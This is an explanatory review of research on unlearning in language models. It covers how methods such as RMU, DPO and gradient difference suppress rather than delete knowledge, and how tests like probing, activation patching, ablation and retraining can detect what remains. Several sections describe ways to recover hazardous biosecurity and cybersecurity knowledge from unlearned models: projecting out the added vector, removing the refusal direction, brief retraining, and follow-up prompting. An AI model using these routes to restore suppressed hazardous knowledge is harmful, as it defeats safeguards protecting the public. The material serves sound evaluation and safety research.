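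A large vector can disable later layers without deleting anything. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and a component of 3 along a direction that represents some fact. If RMU adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to both, the component is still 3, but normalisation now divides the stream by about ten times as much. A later layer then reads 0.03 instead of 0.3, along with a much larger signal that was absent during training.

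Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what this does to the output. They assume that RMU succeeds completely, so that the stream at every hazardous token becomes $c\,u$ plus a small error $\epsilon$. If $g$ stands for the remaining layers, $J$ for its matrix of derivatives at $c\,u$ and $W$ for the unembedding, the logits are approximately

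$$W g(c\,u) + W J \epsilon$$

The first term is the same for every hazardous prompt, so any information about the question that the model can still use must come from the small error. Dang and colleagues argue that this makes the model's predictions more random and less confident, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

Dang and colleagues' analysis also helps explain why RMU acts on early layers. Noise added to the residual stream disturbed the deeper layers of the original models less than the earlier ones, so a vector added late has to be larger to have the same effect. The forget loss also failed to converge at layers where the activations were already longer than $c$. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets $c$ according to the length of the activations and unlearns effectively at most layers.

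Removing the added vector restores only part of the lost scores, which suggests that the vector is not the whole mechanism. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the two directions and projected them out of the residual stream. The unlearned model mostly wrote coherent text again, and its activations moved back towards those of the original model. It recovered about 71% of the lost biosecurity score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score. Applied to Li and colleagues' figures, these recoveries would raise the biosecurity score from 31% to about 54% and the cybersecurity score from 28% to about 35%.

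*probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on LessWrong, repeats the biosecurity test on Llama 3 8B. The original model scored 73.2% and the RMU version 28.0%. Projecting out the estimated direction raised the score to 53.9%, closing 57% of the gap, while random directions had no significant effect. The rise overstates how much usable knowledge returned, because when the RMU model switched to the right answer, its written explanation supported that answer only 40% of the time. The figure was only 63% even on questions it got right both with and without the projection, so much of the incoherence comes from the unlearned model rather than from the recovery.

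### The part that did not come back

Arditi and Chughtai suggest that the unrecovered part reflects a deeper change in the weights. The RMU code trains the output weights of MLP neurons but not their input weights. A neuron that responds to hazardous biology therefore still responds to it, but training may have shifted its output towards the added vector. If so, any useful contribution the neuron used to make is lost, and projecting out the vector cannot restore it. Their preliminary tests of this hypothesis were inconclusive.

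The forget loss offers a related explanation. In the example above, projecting out $u$ turns $(10, 3)$ into $(0, 3)$, which keeps the original content in the second coordinate. If training had gone further and produced $(10, 0)$, the projection would leave $(0, 0)$. In that case, the 3 could have disappeared because the neuron that wrote it now writes something else, or because another neuron has learned to write −3. Only the second would count as internal erasure. Comparing the edited output weights with the originals would show how much of each neuron's old output survives, but nobody seems to have reported this comparison.

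A more mundane possibility is that the projection itself does some harm. It removes everything along the estimated direction, including any component the original model had there. If the estimate is imperfect, it also leaves part of the added vector behind.

Training the Llama 3 RMU model on school mathematics, which teaches no biology, raised its biosecurity score to 69.5%. Most of what the projection failed to recover must therefore still have been in the weights in some form, so the missing 29% or 55% does not measure how much knowledge RMU removed.

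### Methods that train on outputs

RMU computes its loss inside the network, while other methods compute it at the output, either by changing the probability of particular texts or, as Qiu and colleagues describe, by matching a chosen distribution. The evidence suggests that output-based training does not change the stored facts more directly than RMU does, even though it specifies exactly what the model should not produce.

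Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied two such methods. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. The other was gradient difference, which makes the unwanted text less likely while training the model to keep predicting other text. They used each to make Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B forget ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter. They then restored parts of the original model and measured recovery as

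$$1 - \frac{E_{\text{restored}}}{E_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where $E$ is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits. A score of 1 means that the original output has returned completely.

Restoring the output weights of the MLP neurons, five layers at a time, gave scores below 0.001. Restoring the neurons' activations in just the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more. Restoring the attention layers' outputs gave scores above 0.3, and restoring these outputs and the neurons' activations together gave scores that reached 0.9.

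The first result does not show that the output weights still work. If unlearning has silenced a neuron, its output weights have no effect, so restoring them would change nothing even if training had damaged them. The second result shows that the output weights do still work in the last layers, because the unlearned model's own weights produced nearly the original logits once the original activations were restored. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods change how a model retrieves knowledge, not the knowledge itself. However, the original activations already reflect what earlier layers computed, so the high score does not show that training made the important change in the last layers' weights.

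Preference training against offensive language has a similar effect. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe to detect toxic text in GPT-2 Medium and looked for MLP neurons whose output weights pointed in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one neuron's output weights from the residual stream lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which suggests that these neurons help cause toxic output.

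DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the toxic neurons. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Small changes across many layers had shifted the residual stream so that the toxic neurons fired less. For example, if a neuron fires when its reading is above zero, an offset of −0.6 silences it on an input that used to give a reading of 0.4. The researchers call this a bypass, and they restored the toxic behaviour by reactivating the neurons. Both results are about DPO, which suppressed facts in one case and a style of language in the other.

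Two studies from September 2026 help explain why training so often leaves the underlying information in place. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) takes a small model that outputs which attributes an input has and trains it to stop outputting one of them. When two attributes share a direction, a linear edit that removes one also removes the other. A nonlinear output can avoid this. For example, if positive values along the shared direction represent A and negative values represent B, an output that ignores negative values hides B but still shows A. The need to preserve A therefore favors hiding B over deleting it.

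*TULIP* (2026) separates forming a fact from reading it out. The experiment inserts an activation from a model that has learned a fact into a model that never did. Past a certain layer, the second model reads out the answer just as well as the first. Readout is therefore a general skill, so unlearning should leave it alone and remove the earlier computation that forms the fact. The layer where formation ends and readout begins varies widely across inputs. RMU acts at the same layer on every input, so it may block the computation for some facts before it starts and, for others, obscure a result that has already formed.

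### Measuring how deep the change goes

The same kind of transplant can measure how much of the target knowledge an unlearned model retains. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use three models: one that learned the target facts, one trained without them, and one that learned and then unlearned them. They insert the second model's activations into the first, one layer at a time, and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. They then repeat this with the unlearned model's activations. If the log-probability falls as far, the unlearned model's activations are no more useful for producing the answer than those of a model that never learned it.

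The Unlearning Depth Score averages the ratio of the second fall to the first across layers, with each ratio capped between 0 and 1 and more weight given to layers where the first fall is large. Suppose the model trained without the facts causes falls of 2.0 and 1.0 at two layers, and the unlearned model causes falls of 2.0 and 0.25. The ratios are 1 and 0.25, and the weighted average is 0.75. In tests on small Llama models, the score ranked first among 20 measures at distinguishing models that had learned the facts from models that had not, and it detected leftover knowledge that other measures missed.

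RMU is one of the eight methods used to produce the study's 150 unlearned models, but this kind of score is harder to interpret for RMU. An activation dominated by a large vector would ruin the receiving model's answer whether or not the activation still contained the fact. The score would count this as erasure, even though projecting out the vector might make the fact usable again. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of deep unlearning for RMU than for a method that leaves activations at their normal size.

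### Noise and subtraction

Like the copy suppression head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, RMU acts only in certain contexts and leaves the model's other behaviour mostly alone. But L10H7 lowers the probability of one predicted word, which makes the other candidates more likely. RMU adds a vector that does not depend on the answer and makes the right answer less likely by disrupting everything later layers do. This is why the model tends to produce gibberish rather than a plausible alternative.

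Closer natural parallels to RMU are entropy neurons, which lower the model's confidence by increasing the norm of the residual stream, and massive activations, which are extremely large and nearly constant. Both are harmless or useful because the rest of the network developed alongside them, and late layers even cancel massive activations before the output. RMU, by contrast, adds its vector to a finished network and trains no later layer to remove it.

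Output-based unlearning may resemble the natural cases more closely. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured each neuron's influence on the probability of an answer before and after unlearning, multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of that probability with respect to the activation. The result is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it opposes it. If unlearning deleted knowledge, the supporting influence should shrink. In Llama 3.2 3B, under most of the methods they tested, the opposing influence grew more than the supporting influence fell.

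They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" and describe them as inhibitors that hide knowledge while the neurons that encode it stay intact. When they modified the gradient difference method to penalize new opposing influence, later training brought back much less of the forgotten knowledge, which supports this account. "Inhibitor" fits RMU less well, though they tested it too. A neuron that writes a large random vector would also lower the answer's probability, so it would count as opposing the answer even if it didn't target that answer specifically.

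### Whether unlearning recruits existing suppressors

Unlearning does not add neurons to a network, so these inhibitors must be existing neurons whose influence has changed, although the word "spurious" suggests they are new. Either they used to support or ignore the answer and now oppose it, or they already opposed it and now do so more strongly. Yang and colleagues favour the first description, but their main comparison cannot rule out the second, because it adds up the growth in opposing influence across neurons regardless of each neuron's earlier effect on the answer.

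As of December 2026, no published study appears to show that unlearning uses suppressors the model already had. The most direct test concerns refusal. Chat models decline harmful requests partly through a single direction in their activations, and an unlearning method could in principle hide knowledge by triggering that mechanism. The Llama 3 experiments tested this by removing the refusal direction from six unlearned models. Only one, a variant of RMU, gave a clear result. Its refusals fell from 98% to zero, but its biosecurity score did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that unlearning did not use the refusal mechanism in that model, but the experiment did not test copy suppression heads or suppression neurons.

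RMU is unlikely to recruit the attention heads or neurons that already suppress tokens in a model. It trains a few early MLP layers, so it cannot change the weights of a late attention head, although it can change the head's input. The last MLP layers of models unlearned with DPO or gradient difference are a better place to look. Hong and colleagues found that restoring activations there brought back most of the original output, and Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the last layer of ordinary models that lower the logits of particular tokens. A researcher could rank those neurons by how strongly they opposed an answer before unlearning, then check whether the same neurons account for the increased opposition afterwards.

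Unlearning may or may not recruit natural suppressors. If it weakened the prediction of an answer in earlier layers, a natural suppressor would become less active, as in anti-erasure. Recruitment is more plausible where the earlier layers keep predicting the answer, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest they often do.

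## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) includes a question about the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. Suppose a model knows the answer is 1975, and its developers train it to forget the date. If it now picks 1978, the date may be gone from the weights, but the model would give the same answer if a late neuron cancelled "1975" just before the output, or if scrambled activations stopped later layers from using the knowledge they store.

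To look for the missing date, researchers can ask the question in other forms, search the activations at each layer, swap activations between models, disable whatever seems to suppress the answer, or train the model briefly and see whether the date returns. A model passes if the test finds no trace of the date. Either result can mislead, often because of the same mechanisms that cancel or restore information in ordinary models.

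### Asking in other forms

A wrong answer to one question shows only that the model does not produce the date in that setting. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) criticizes benchmarks such as WMDP for relying on direct, isolated questions. A component that suppresses "1975" after one wording may not suppress it after another, so a better test rewords the question, reorders the options or continues the conversation.

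Some right answers will be lucky guesses, so the results need a baseline. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) provides one for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Of the science questions that the unlearned models got wrong with the options in their original order, they answered 25% correctly in every rotated and reversed order. For a model retrained without the questions, the figure was 6%, so most of the 25% probably reflects knowledge that unlearning had hidden. On another benchmark the figures were 9% and 7%, which is no real difference.

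Further conversation can also bring answers back. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, unlearned biosecurity knowledge from Llama 3 8B using RMU and two methods that train on outputs: gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less likely, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats that text as a rejected response. After the model's first answer, they either told it when the answer was wrong, told it so and removed that option, or only asked it to reconsider.

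| Model | First answer correct (%) | Changed a wrong answer when told (%) | Correct once the wrong option was removed (%) | Correct after reconsidering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 99.8 | 48.9 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 58.1 | 67.5 | 41.5 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 98.6 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 17.6 | 36.8 | 26.8 |

With one option removed, guessing gives 33% accuracy. Gradient ascent and NPO score far above that, and even above the original model. They beat the original because it retries only the questions that were hardest for it, while the unlearned models retry many that the original could answer. The last column is the most convincing evidence that the knowledge remains, since a request to reconsider contains no information about the answer.

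RMU passes the behavioural tests almost perfectly. The model rarely changed its answer even when told it was wrong, and it still scored close to chance when its wrong answer was removed and it had to choose another. Pan and Wang suspect rigidity, but that can't explain the second result. Scrambled activations would explain both. In Zephyr-7B, projecting out the vector that RMU adds restored most of the lost biosecurity score, so a model can pass nearly every behavioural test while its weights still hold much of the knowledge.

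A failure is stronger evidence, but it depends on how the researcher scores the answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, scored multiple-choice questions both by the most probable letter and by the most probable answer text. After brief retraining, models unlearned with NPO regained their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text. Two researchers who each used a different one of these scores could have reached opposite conclusions.

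The prompt may also supply answers. Some tests place an automatically optimised string of 100 tokens before every question. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to specify the right answers to 55% of a biosecurity test with nearly 1,300 questions. This doesn't show that the string actually contains the answers. The tests they criticise fitted the string to fewer than ten questions, so it could hardly have encoded the answers to all the others.

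### Searching each layer

A researcher could train a probe to decode years from activations on other historical events, then apply it to the question about Juan Carlos. If the probe decodes 1975 at layer 12 of the unlearned model, but not in a model that never learned the date, the unlearned model still computes the date. Some later component must be keeping it from the output.

The probe may find nothing because of ordinary internal erasure. Suppose the model writes the date at layer 10, uses it at layer 14 and cancels it at layer 15. A probe at layer 16 would find nothing even in the original model, just as probes stop detecting the pieces of a word in the early layers of Llama. Results from a layer are therefore informative only if the probe succeeds there in the original model. Other positions matter too, since the date might remain at "Carlos" after the model has erased it from the end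 of the question.

Probes also miss knowledge that the model does not use on the input being probed, which is why they find little in RMU models. Deeb and Roger point out that a suitable prompt can still get answers from those models.

Another weakness of the logit lens is that it reads every layer through the same unembedding. Lee and colleagues, who developed the Unlearning Depth Score, examined a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to its old answers. For one of those answers, "historical fiction", the logit lens indicated complete erasure from layer 7 to layer 13 and gave an overall erasure score of 0.801 out of 1. When the researchers inserted the same activations into the original model, its later layers could still use them to produce the answer, and the score was only 0.209. Unlearning had apparently moved the information to directions that the unembedding does not read. A new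 probe trained on the unlearned model might have found it.

Weak signals are also easy to miss. If unlearning shrinks a signal from 5 to 0.05 when the fact is present, and the signal stays at zero when the fact is absent, a sensitive probe can still separate the two cases perfectly. *Hidden not Deleted* therefore recommends separately measuring how large a signal is and how well it distinguishes inputs, and including inputs where the target is absent.

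### Patching activations between models

Activation patching uses a model, rather than a probe, to test what information activations contain. The Unlearning Depth Score patches the unlearned model's activations into the original model at the position where the original should predict "1975". Activations from a model that was never taught the fact provide the baseline for full erasure.

To guard against natural erasure, the score excludes any layer where swapping in activations from the never-taught model lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.05 or less. The swap makes little difference at a layer where the original model has already erased the date from that position.

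Lee and colleagues checked the scale using Llama models with 1 billion parameters, trained on different parts of TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of the target facts scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000, so the score is roughly proportional to the share of facts a model lacks. The team also compared 30 models trained on the facts with 30 trained without them. The score correctly ranked pairs made up of one model from each group 97.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the logit lens. A threshold of 0.77 best separated the two groups.

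By that standard, most of the unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tested fail. They chose the best version of each of eight methods without using the depth score, and only two scored above 0.77. UNDIAL, which trains a model towards its own predictions with the target tokens made less likely, scored 0.871, and AltPO, which teaches plausible alternative answers, scored 0.816. RMU scored 0.667, NPO 0.619 and gradient difference 0.515.

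Scores for individual facts can differ greatly from a model's average. One model trained to answer "I don't know" had an average score of 0.076, but its 21 yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624 and its questions about people's names averaged 0.025. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" contradicts a yes or a no, so training changes how the model processes the question, whereas it has no particular relation to a name. An audit of one fact about Juan Carlos therefore needs a score for that fact.

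The original model, which receives the swapped activations, can distort the result because it also stores the date. If a researcher swaps activations only at the last position in layer 5, the model's later layers can still use "Juan Carlos" from earlier positions to look up the date. Later components can also compensate for part of what the swap removed, an effect called self-repair. Dividing by the effect of the never-taught model's activations corrects for compensation only if it is the same for both sets of activations.

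A receiver that never learned the fact avoids this problem. *TULIP* used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one that had learned all the TOFU facts and one that had learned all but 5% of them. On the missing facts, the second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because many are stock phrases. With an activation transplanted from the first copy, it predicted 100%. That alone is unsurprising, because the last layer's activation already determines the output. The earliest layer from which the transplant keeps working is more informative. An unlearned model could replace the first copy as the source. If its activations at a middle layer produced "1975" in a model that never learned the date, the unlearned model must still be forming the answer.

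The *TULIP* experiment also weakens a popular argument that knowledge was only suppressed if restoring the original model's activations brings it back. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applies this reasoning to 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. It restores selected features from the original model inside the unlearned one, and counts the knowledge as suppressed rather than deleted if the forgotten class reappears. Hong and colleagues made a similar inference about language models after restoring original activations. But in the *TULIP* experiment, a model that had never learned the facts also gave the right answers when it received the right activations. Recovery may therefore show only that the unlearned model can still turn activations into words. The natural control is to restore the same features in a model retrained without the data. The control might support the conclusion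 about image classifiers, because a classifier has separate output weights for each class, and a model that never saw the class may be unable to name it.

### Disabling a suspected suppressor

If a neuron is suppressing the date, ablating it should bring the date back. Influence scores could identify which neurons to test. Using such scores, Yang and colleagues found that negative influence on an answer often grows more than positive influence falls. A researcher could ablate the neurons that had developed the strongest negative influence on "1975" and ask the question again.

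The return of "1975" after ablation is good evidence of suppression if its logit rises more than those of the other three years. Without that comparison, the result could mislead, because ablating a neuron that lowers the logits of all years would also raise this one. As a second control, the same ablation in a model that never learned the date should not raise the logit of "1975" more than the others.

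If the date stays hidden, another suppressor may have compensated. Suppose the model's stored knowledge still adds 3.0 to the logit of "1975". Neuron A, which unlearning has changed, subtracts 2.0. Neuron B was there all along and subtracts 80% of whatever remains:

| Ablated | Stored support | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| A | 3.0 | 0 | −2.4 | 0.6 |
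| A and B | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Ablating A raises the logit by only 0.4, so A looks unimportant and the date looks gone. The negative heads in GPT-2 Small behave this way, since L11H10 suppresses more when L10H7 is missing. Measuring direct effects in the unlearned model would reveal the 3.0 without any ablation.

Self-repair can also mislead a researcher about which weights to inspect. When the researcher ablates the attention layer that supplies "1975" in the original model, later layers may make up for most of what was lost. The researcher may then conclude that the date comes from somewhere else. After unlearning, a check of the other weights would find no change and no trace of the date, but it would not have covered the layer that supplied it.

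This test has given mixed results. Removing the refusal direction from an unlearned Llama 3 model did not restore its biosecurity knowledge. In the small network studied in *Hidden not Deleted*, resetting one bias to its value in a checkpoint saved before the suppression partly exposed a hidden feature. Resetting the same bias did not expose the feature when training could change the network's internal representation. A suppressor may therefore be only part of what changed.

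### Relearning a concept after pruning

In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model further and check what removed knowledge returns. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested a drastic form of removal on three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, which they had trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each neuron responded to place names than to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling task.

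After pruning, DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two epochs (passes through the training data) of retraining, it was back to 0.915. The layer with the highest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names also changed, from the last layer (22%) before pruning to layer 4 (20%) after retraining. The neurons that took over the concept of place names tended to be ones that had already responded to related words.

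Unlike self-repair, this recovery involved changing the weights. The score of 0.034 came from a normal run, in which later components could already have compensated but did not. Retraining can also bring in information from the training data, so recovery only shows that knowledge was left in the weights if the data could not have supplied it.

The retraining data could have supplied all of the recovered knowledge, because its examples labelled place names. DistilBERT had needed only three epochs to learn the task originally, so recovering in two is not obviously faster than learning it afresh. DistilGPT2 recovered sooner after concept pruning than after random pruning, but it had also lost much less. Removing the concept neurons lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The study shows that a network can rebuild a concept using different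 neurons, which matters for unlearning by neuron deletion, but it does not show that the concept had survived the pruning.

### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger designed their test to prevent the retraining data from supplying the answer. They define removal using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If $Y$ is the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ is the trained weights and $U$ is the unlearning method, the method has removed the answer when

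$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

In the example, if Juan Carlos had become king in 1976 and the training text had said so, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate how much a large model's weights still depend on the year, so the researchers estimate it by trying to recover the year from the model.

One test is to unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, retrain the model on some of them (T), and test it on the rest (V). Suppose T includes the release of Pac-Man in 1980 and V includes the accession of Juan Carlos in 1975. The model can't infer the second date from the first. But if unlearning taught the model to suppress dates in general, retraining on Pac-Man and hundreds of other events should weaken that suppression, and the model should recall 1975 again. Retraining on the Juan Carlos question itself would give the model the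 answer, so a correct answer would not show whether the knowledge survived unlearning or came from retraining.

In most of the experiments, the model was Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at settings that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. Their recovery rate is

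$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining (historical dates, academic subjects and hazardous knowledge), the rate was at least 88% for every method. Retraining still restored most of the historical dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain the failure.

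Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts. They taught the model random birth years for random names, then unlearned them. Recovery remained high for RMU but was below 35% for the two other methods. The rate includes lucky guesses, so even a model that had lost everything would recover about 25% on four-option questions, which means these two methods came close to passing. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. The evidence that the Unlearning Depth Score is reliable also comes from TOFU.

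Retraining on some hidden facts may recover others only because a single mechanism suppresses them all. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that suppressed some people's birth years but still gave others. They first taught it the years by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress the chosen years, so the knowledge was certainly still in the weights. Accuracy on the suppressed years was 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

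The test can still produce a false pass if unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the network, because relaxing the suppression of Pac-Man's date would then not help recover Juan Carlos's. Deeb and Roger note that the test does not work for abilities such as programming, because nobody can divide them into pieces that do not help with one another.

### Whether retraining teaches the answer

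Feng and colleagues argue that retraining can raise a model's scores on facts it never knew. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have been remembering the answers. The questions must share some pattern that helps a model choose the right option, perhaps in how the wrong options are worded.

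The best control is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts. When Deeb and Roger did this for the random birth years, the highest accuracy they could reach was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An earlier version of their study shows why such care matters. Retraining seemed to recover the unlearned information after all three unlearning methods, but the dataset mistakenly included some names more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods.

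Teaching cannot easily explain the largest recoveries. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, in which a model scored 64.4% on biosecurity questions before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% after. Training on five examples from outside the unlearned material raised its score to 62.4%, and so few examples could not have contained the answers to the test.

When an unlearned model recovers facts gradually during further training, researchers need to compare its learning curve with that of a model retrained without those facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) gives both models the same further training. Its models store a network of linked facts as vectors, and the retrained model also partly recovers the missing facts, probably because related facts help to predict them. A researcher who compared the unlearned model only with its own earlier score would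 have counted some of this ordinary learning as leftover knowledge.

Lee and colleagues made this comparison for language models. They trained both unlearned models and a model that had never learned the target facts on those facts for one epoch. To score how similar the two improvements were, they divided the difference between them by the sum of their sizes and subtracted the result from 1, so equal improvements score 1. When they measured improvement by how many words a model's answers shared with the correct ones, the average score was 0.203. For a single pair of models, that score would mean the unlearned one gained about nine times as much. Part of this gain may be recovered fluency rather than recovered facts, since unlearning often damages a model's ability to answer at all. When they used the probability of the correct answer instead, the average was 0.642, which corresponds to one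 model changing about twice as much as the other.

### What makes forgotten answers return

Retraining can restore forgotten knowledge even when the retraining data is about a different subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model forget ten authors from the TOFU benchmark, then tested whether retraining brought back their full names. They retrained the model either on other questions about the same ten authors or on questions worded almost like the test questions but asking for different authors' names. The similarly worded questions brought back more names with all three unlearning methods they tried. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the same authors recovered no names, while retraining on the similarly worded questions restored names within a few updates.

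Unlearning had mainly impaired the models' ability to begin the answer. Yoon and colleagues found that it raised the loss on stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than the loss on the names themselves. Retraining on other authors restored those phrases, and the models could then produce the names again. This is indirect output suppression, because the models had lost the words that normally lead up to the answer.

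Yoon and colleagues also found a flaw in some earlier comparisons, which trained on each dataset for one epoch. Larger datasets therefore gave the model more updates, and recovery sometimes peaked before the epoch ended. When the researchers trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best result at any step, related text lost most of its advantage. On a test about Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the character.

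After 50 unlearning steps on varied rewordings of the target questions, no names returned, and the model kept more of its other knowledge than it did without the rewording. The names may be gone, or similarly worded questions may just no longer bring them back. Finding out would require different retraining data or a patching test.

Newer methods resist relearning better but do not prevent it. After unlearning with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), TOFU answers returned more slowly than after gradient ascent, NPO or training to answer "I don't know", but faster than in a model retrained without the data. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) reports that hazardous knowledge returned more slowly in three recent models from the Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, but that strong enough retraining partly restored it. The paper's unlearned Qwen3-8B failed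 the behavioural test even before any retraining, averaging 38.9% on hazardous questions where guessing would average 25%.

### Combining the tests

The tests are more useful together because their false passes have different causes. Assuming that the researcher includes the controls above, the three possible states of the Juan Carlos model would probably give these results:

| Test | A late neuron cancels the date | A large vector scrambles activations | The weights no longer hold the date |
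|---|---|---|---|
| Other forms of the question | 1975 sometimes returns | Near chance | Near chance |
| Probe in the middle layers | Reads 1975 | Finds little | Finds nothing |
| Patching in the middle layers | Looks intact | Looks erased | Looks erased |
| Disabling the suspected cause | 1975 returns | 1975 may return | No change |
| Retraining on other facts | 1975 returns | 1975 returns | No change |

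Behavioural tests, probes and patching cannot distinguish scrambling from removal, so a model unlearned with RMU needs at least one of the other two tests. A fact with its own suppressor might stay hidden after the model is retrained on other facts, but a probe or patching in the middle layers should find it. No published study appears to have run all five tests on the same facts.

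## Unlearning methods that target where knowledge is stored

Most unlearning methods leave a fact in the weights and only keep it from reaching the output, which is why training on other facts often brings it back. If researchers knew which weights stored the fact, they could change those weights instead.

### Editing the lookup or the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this idea on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built on earlier research that divides factual recall into two stages, which they call fact lookup and attribute extraction. During fact lookup, when a model processes an athlete's name, some of its MLP layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream. During attribute extraction, later attention heads and MLPs turn that information into the next word. The researchers expected edits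 to the extraction stage to be fragile, because the sport would still be in the stream and a different kind of prompt might retrieve it by another route.

To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport after each layer, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They compared this with causal tracing, which ranks components by their effect on the final answer and so tends to select the extraction stage. They then trained only the chosen components so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, with the same number of trainable weights in each case.

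Models edited at the lookup layers also gave the new sport in multiple-choice questions, over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in any other way. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information in models whose edits were guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% in models edited at the lookup layers.

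If that 20% is plain accuracy, it is lower than a model would get by guessing among three sports. The false sports were probably still in place, so the edit was more a durable overwrite than a removal. The retraining evidence also comes from only one task. On a second set of facts, retraining recovered nothing, whichever components the researchers had edited. Probes also found less of the original sport after lookup edits, but this evidence is partly circular because the researchers had used probes to choose the layers.

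### Removing what facts have in common

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, blame the failures of unlearning on what the updates have in common with other facts. When a model trains on one token, the weight matrix $W$ of a linear layer changes by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^\top$$

where $a$ is the activation entering the layer, $g$ is the gradient at its output and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a different input $b$, the layer's output then changes by $-\eta\, g\,(a \cdot b)$. The more $b$ overlaps with $a$, the more the update disturbs it.

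Suppose the activation $a$ is $(3, 1, 0)$ for "The capital of France is" and $(3, 0, 1)$ for "The capital of Spain is", where the 3 represents what the sentences share. The dot product of the first activation with itself is 10 and with the second is 9, so an update against "Paris" affects the Spanish sentence 90% as strongly as the French one. In a small Llama model, Sondej and Yang found that unlearning "Paris" disrupted "Madrid" 84% as strongly. If we remove the shared coordinate from $a$ before computing the update, the dot products become 1 and 0, so the update still affects the French sentence but no longer affects the Spanish one.

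Their method, CIR, learns the directions for this subtraction from the unlearning text. For each MLP it trains, it collects the incoming activations and the gradients at the output, then finds the mean of each and the directions in which each varies most. It removes the mean and 24 of these directions from the activations, removes the mean and 36 directions from the gradients, and builds the update from what remains. CIR therefore treats whatever all the hazardous sentences share as irrelevant. RMU does nearly the opposite, because it responds to the hazardous topic as a whole.

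The training objective also differs from RMU's. It penalises each MLP's output for pointing in its original direction, and the penalty falls to zero once the dot product of the two is no longer positive. The objective therefore does not reward a layer for writing the opposite of its old output. Training could still bring the penalty to zero by making some neurons cancel others, because the penalty depends only on the layer's total output.

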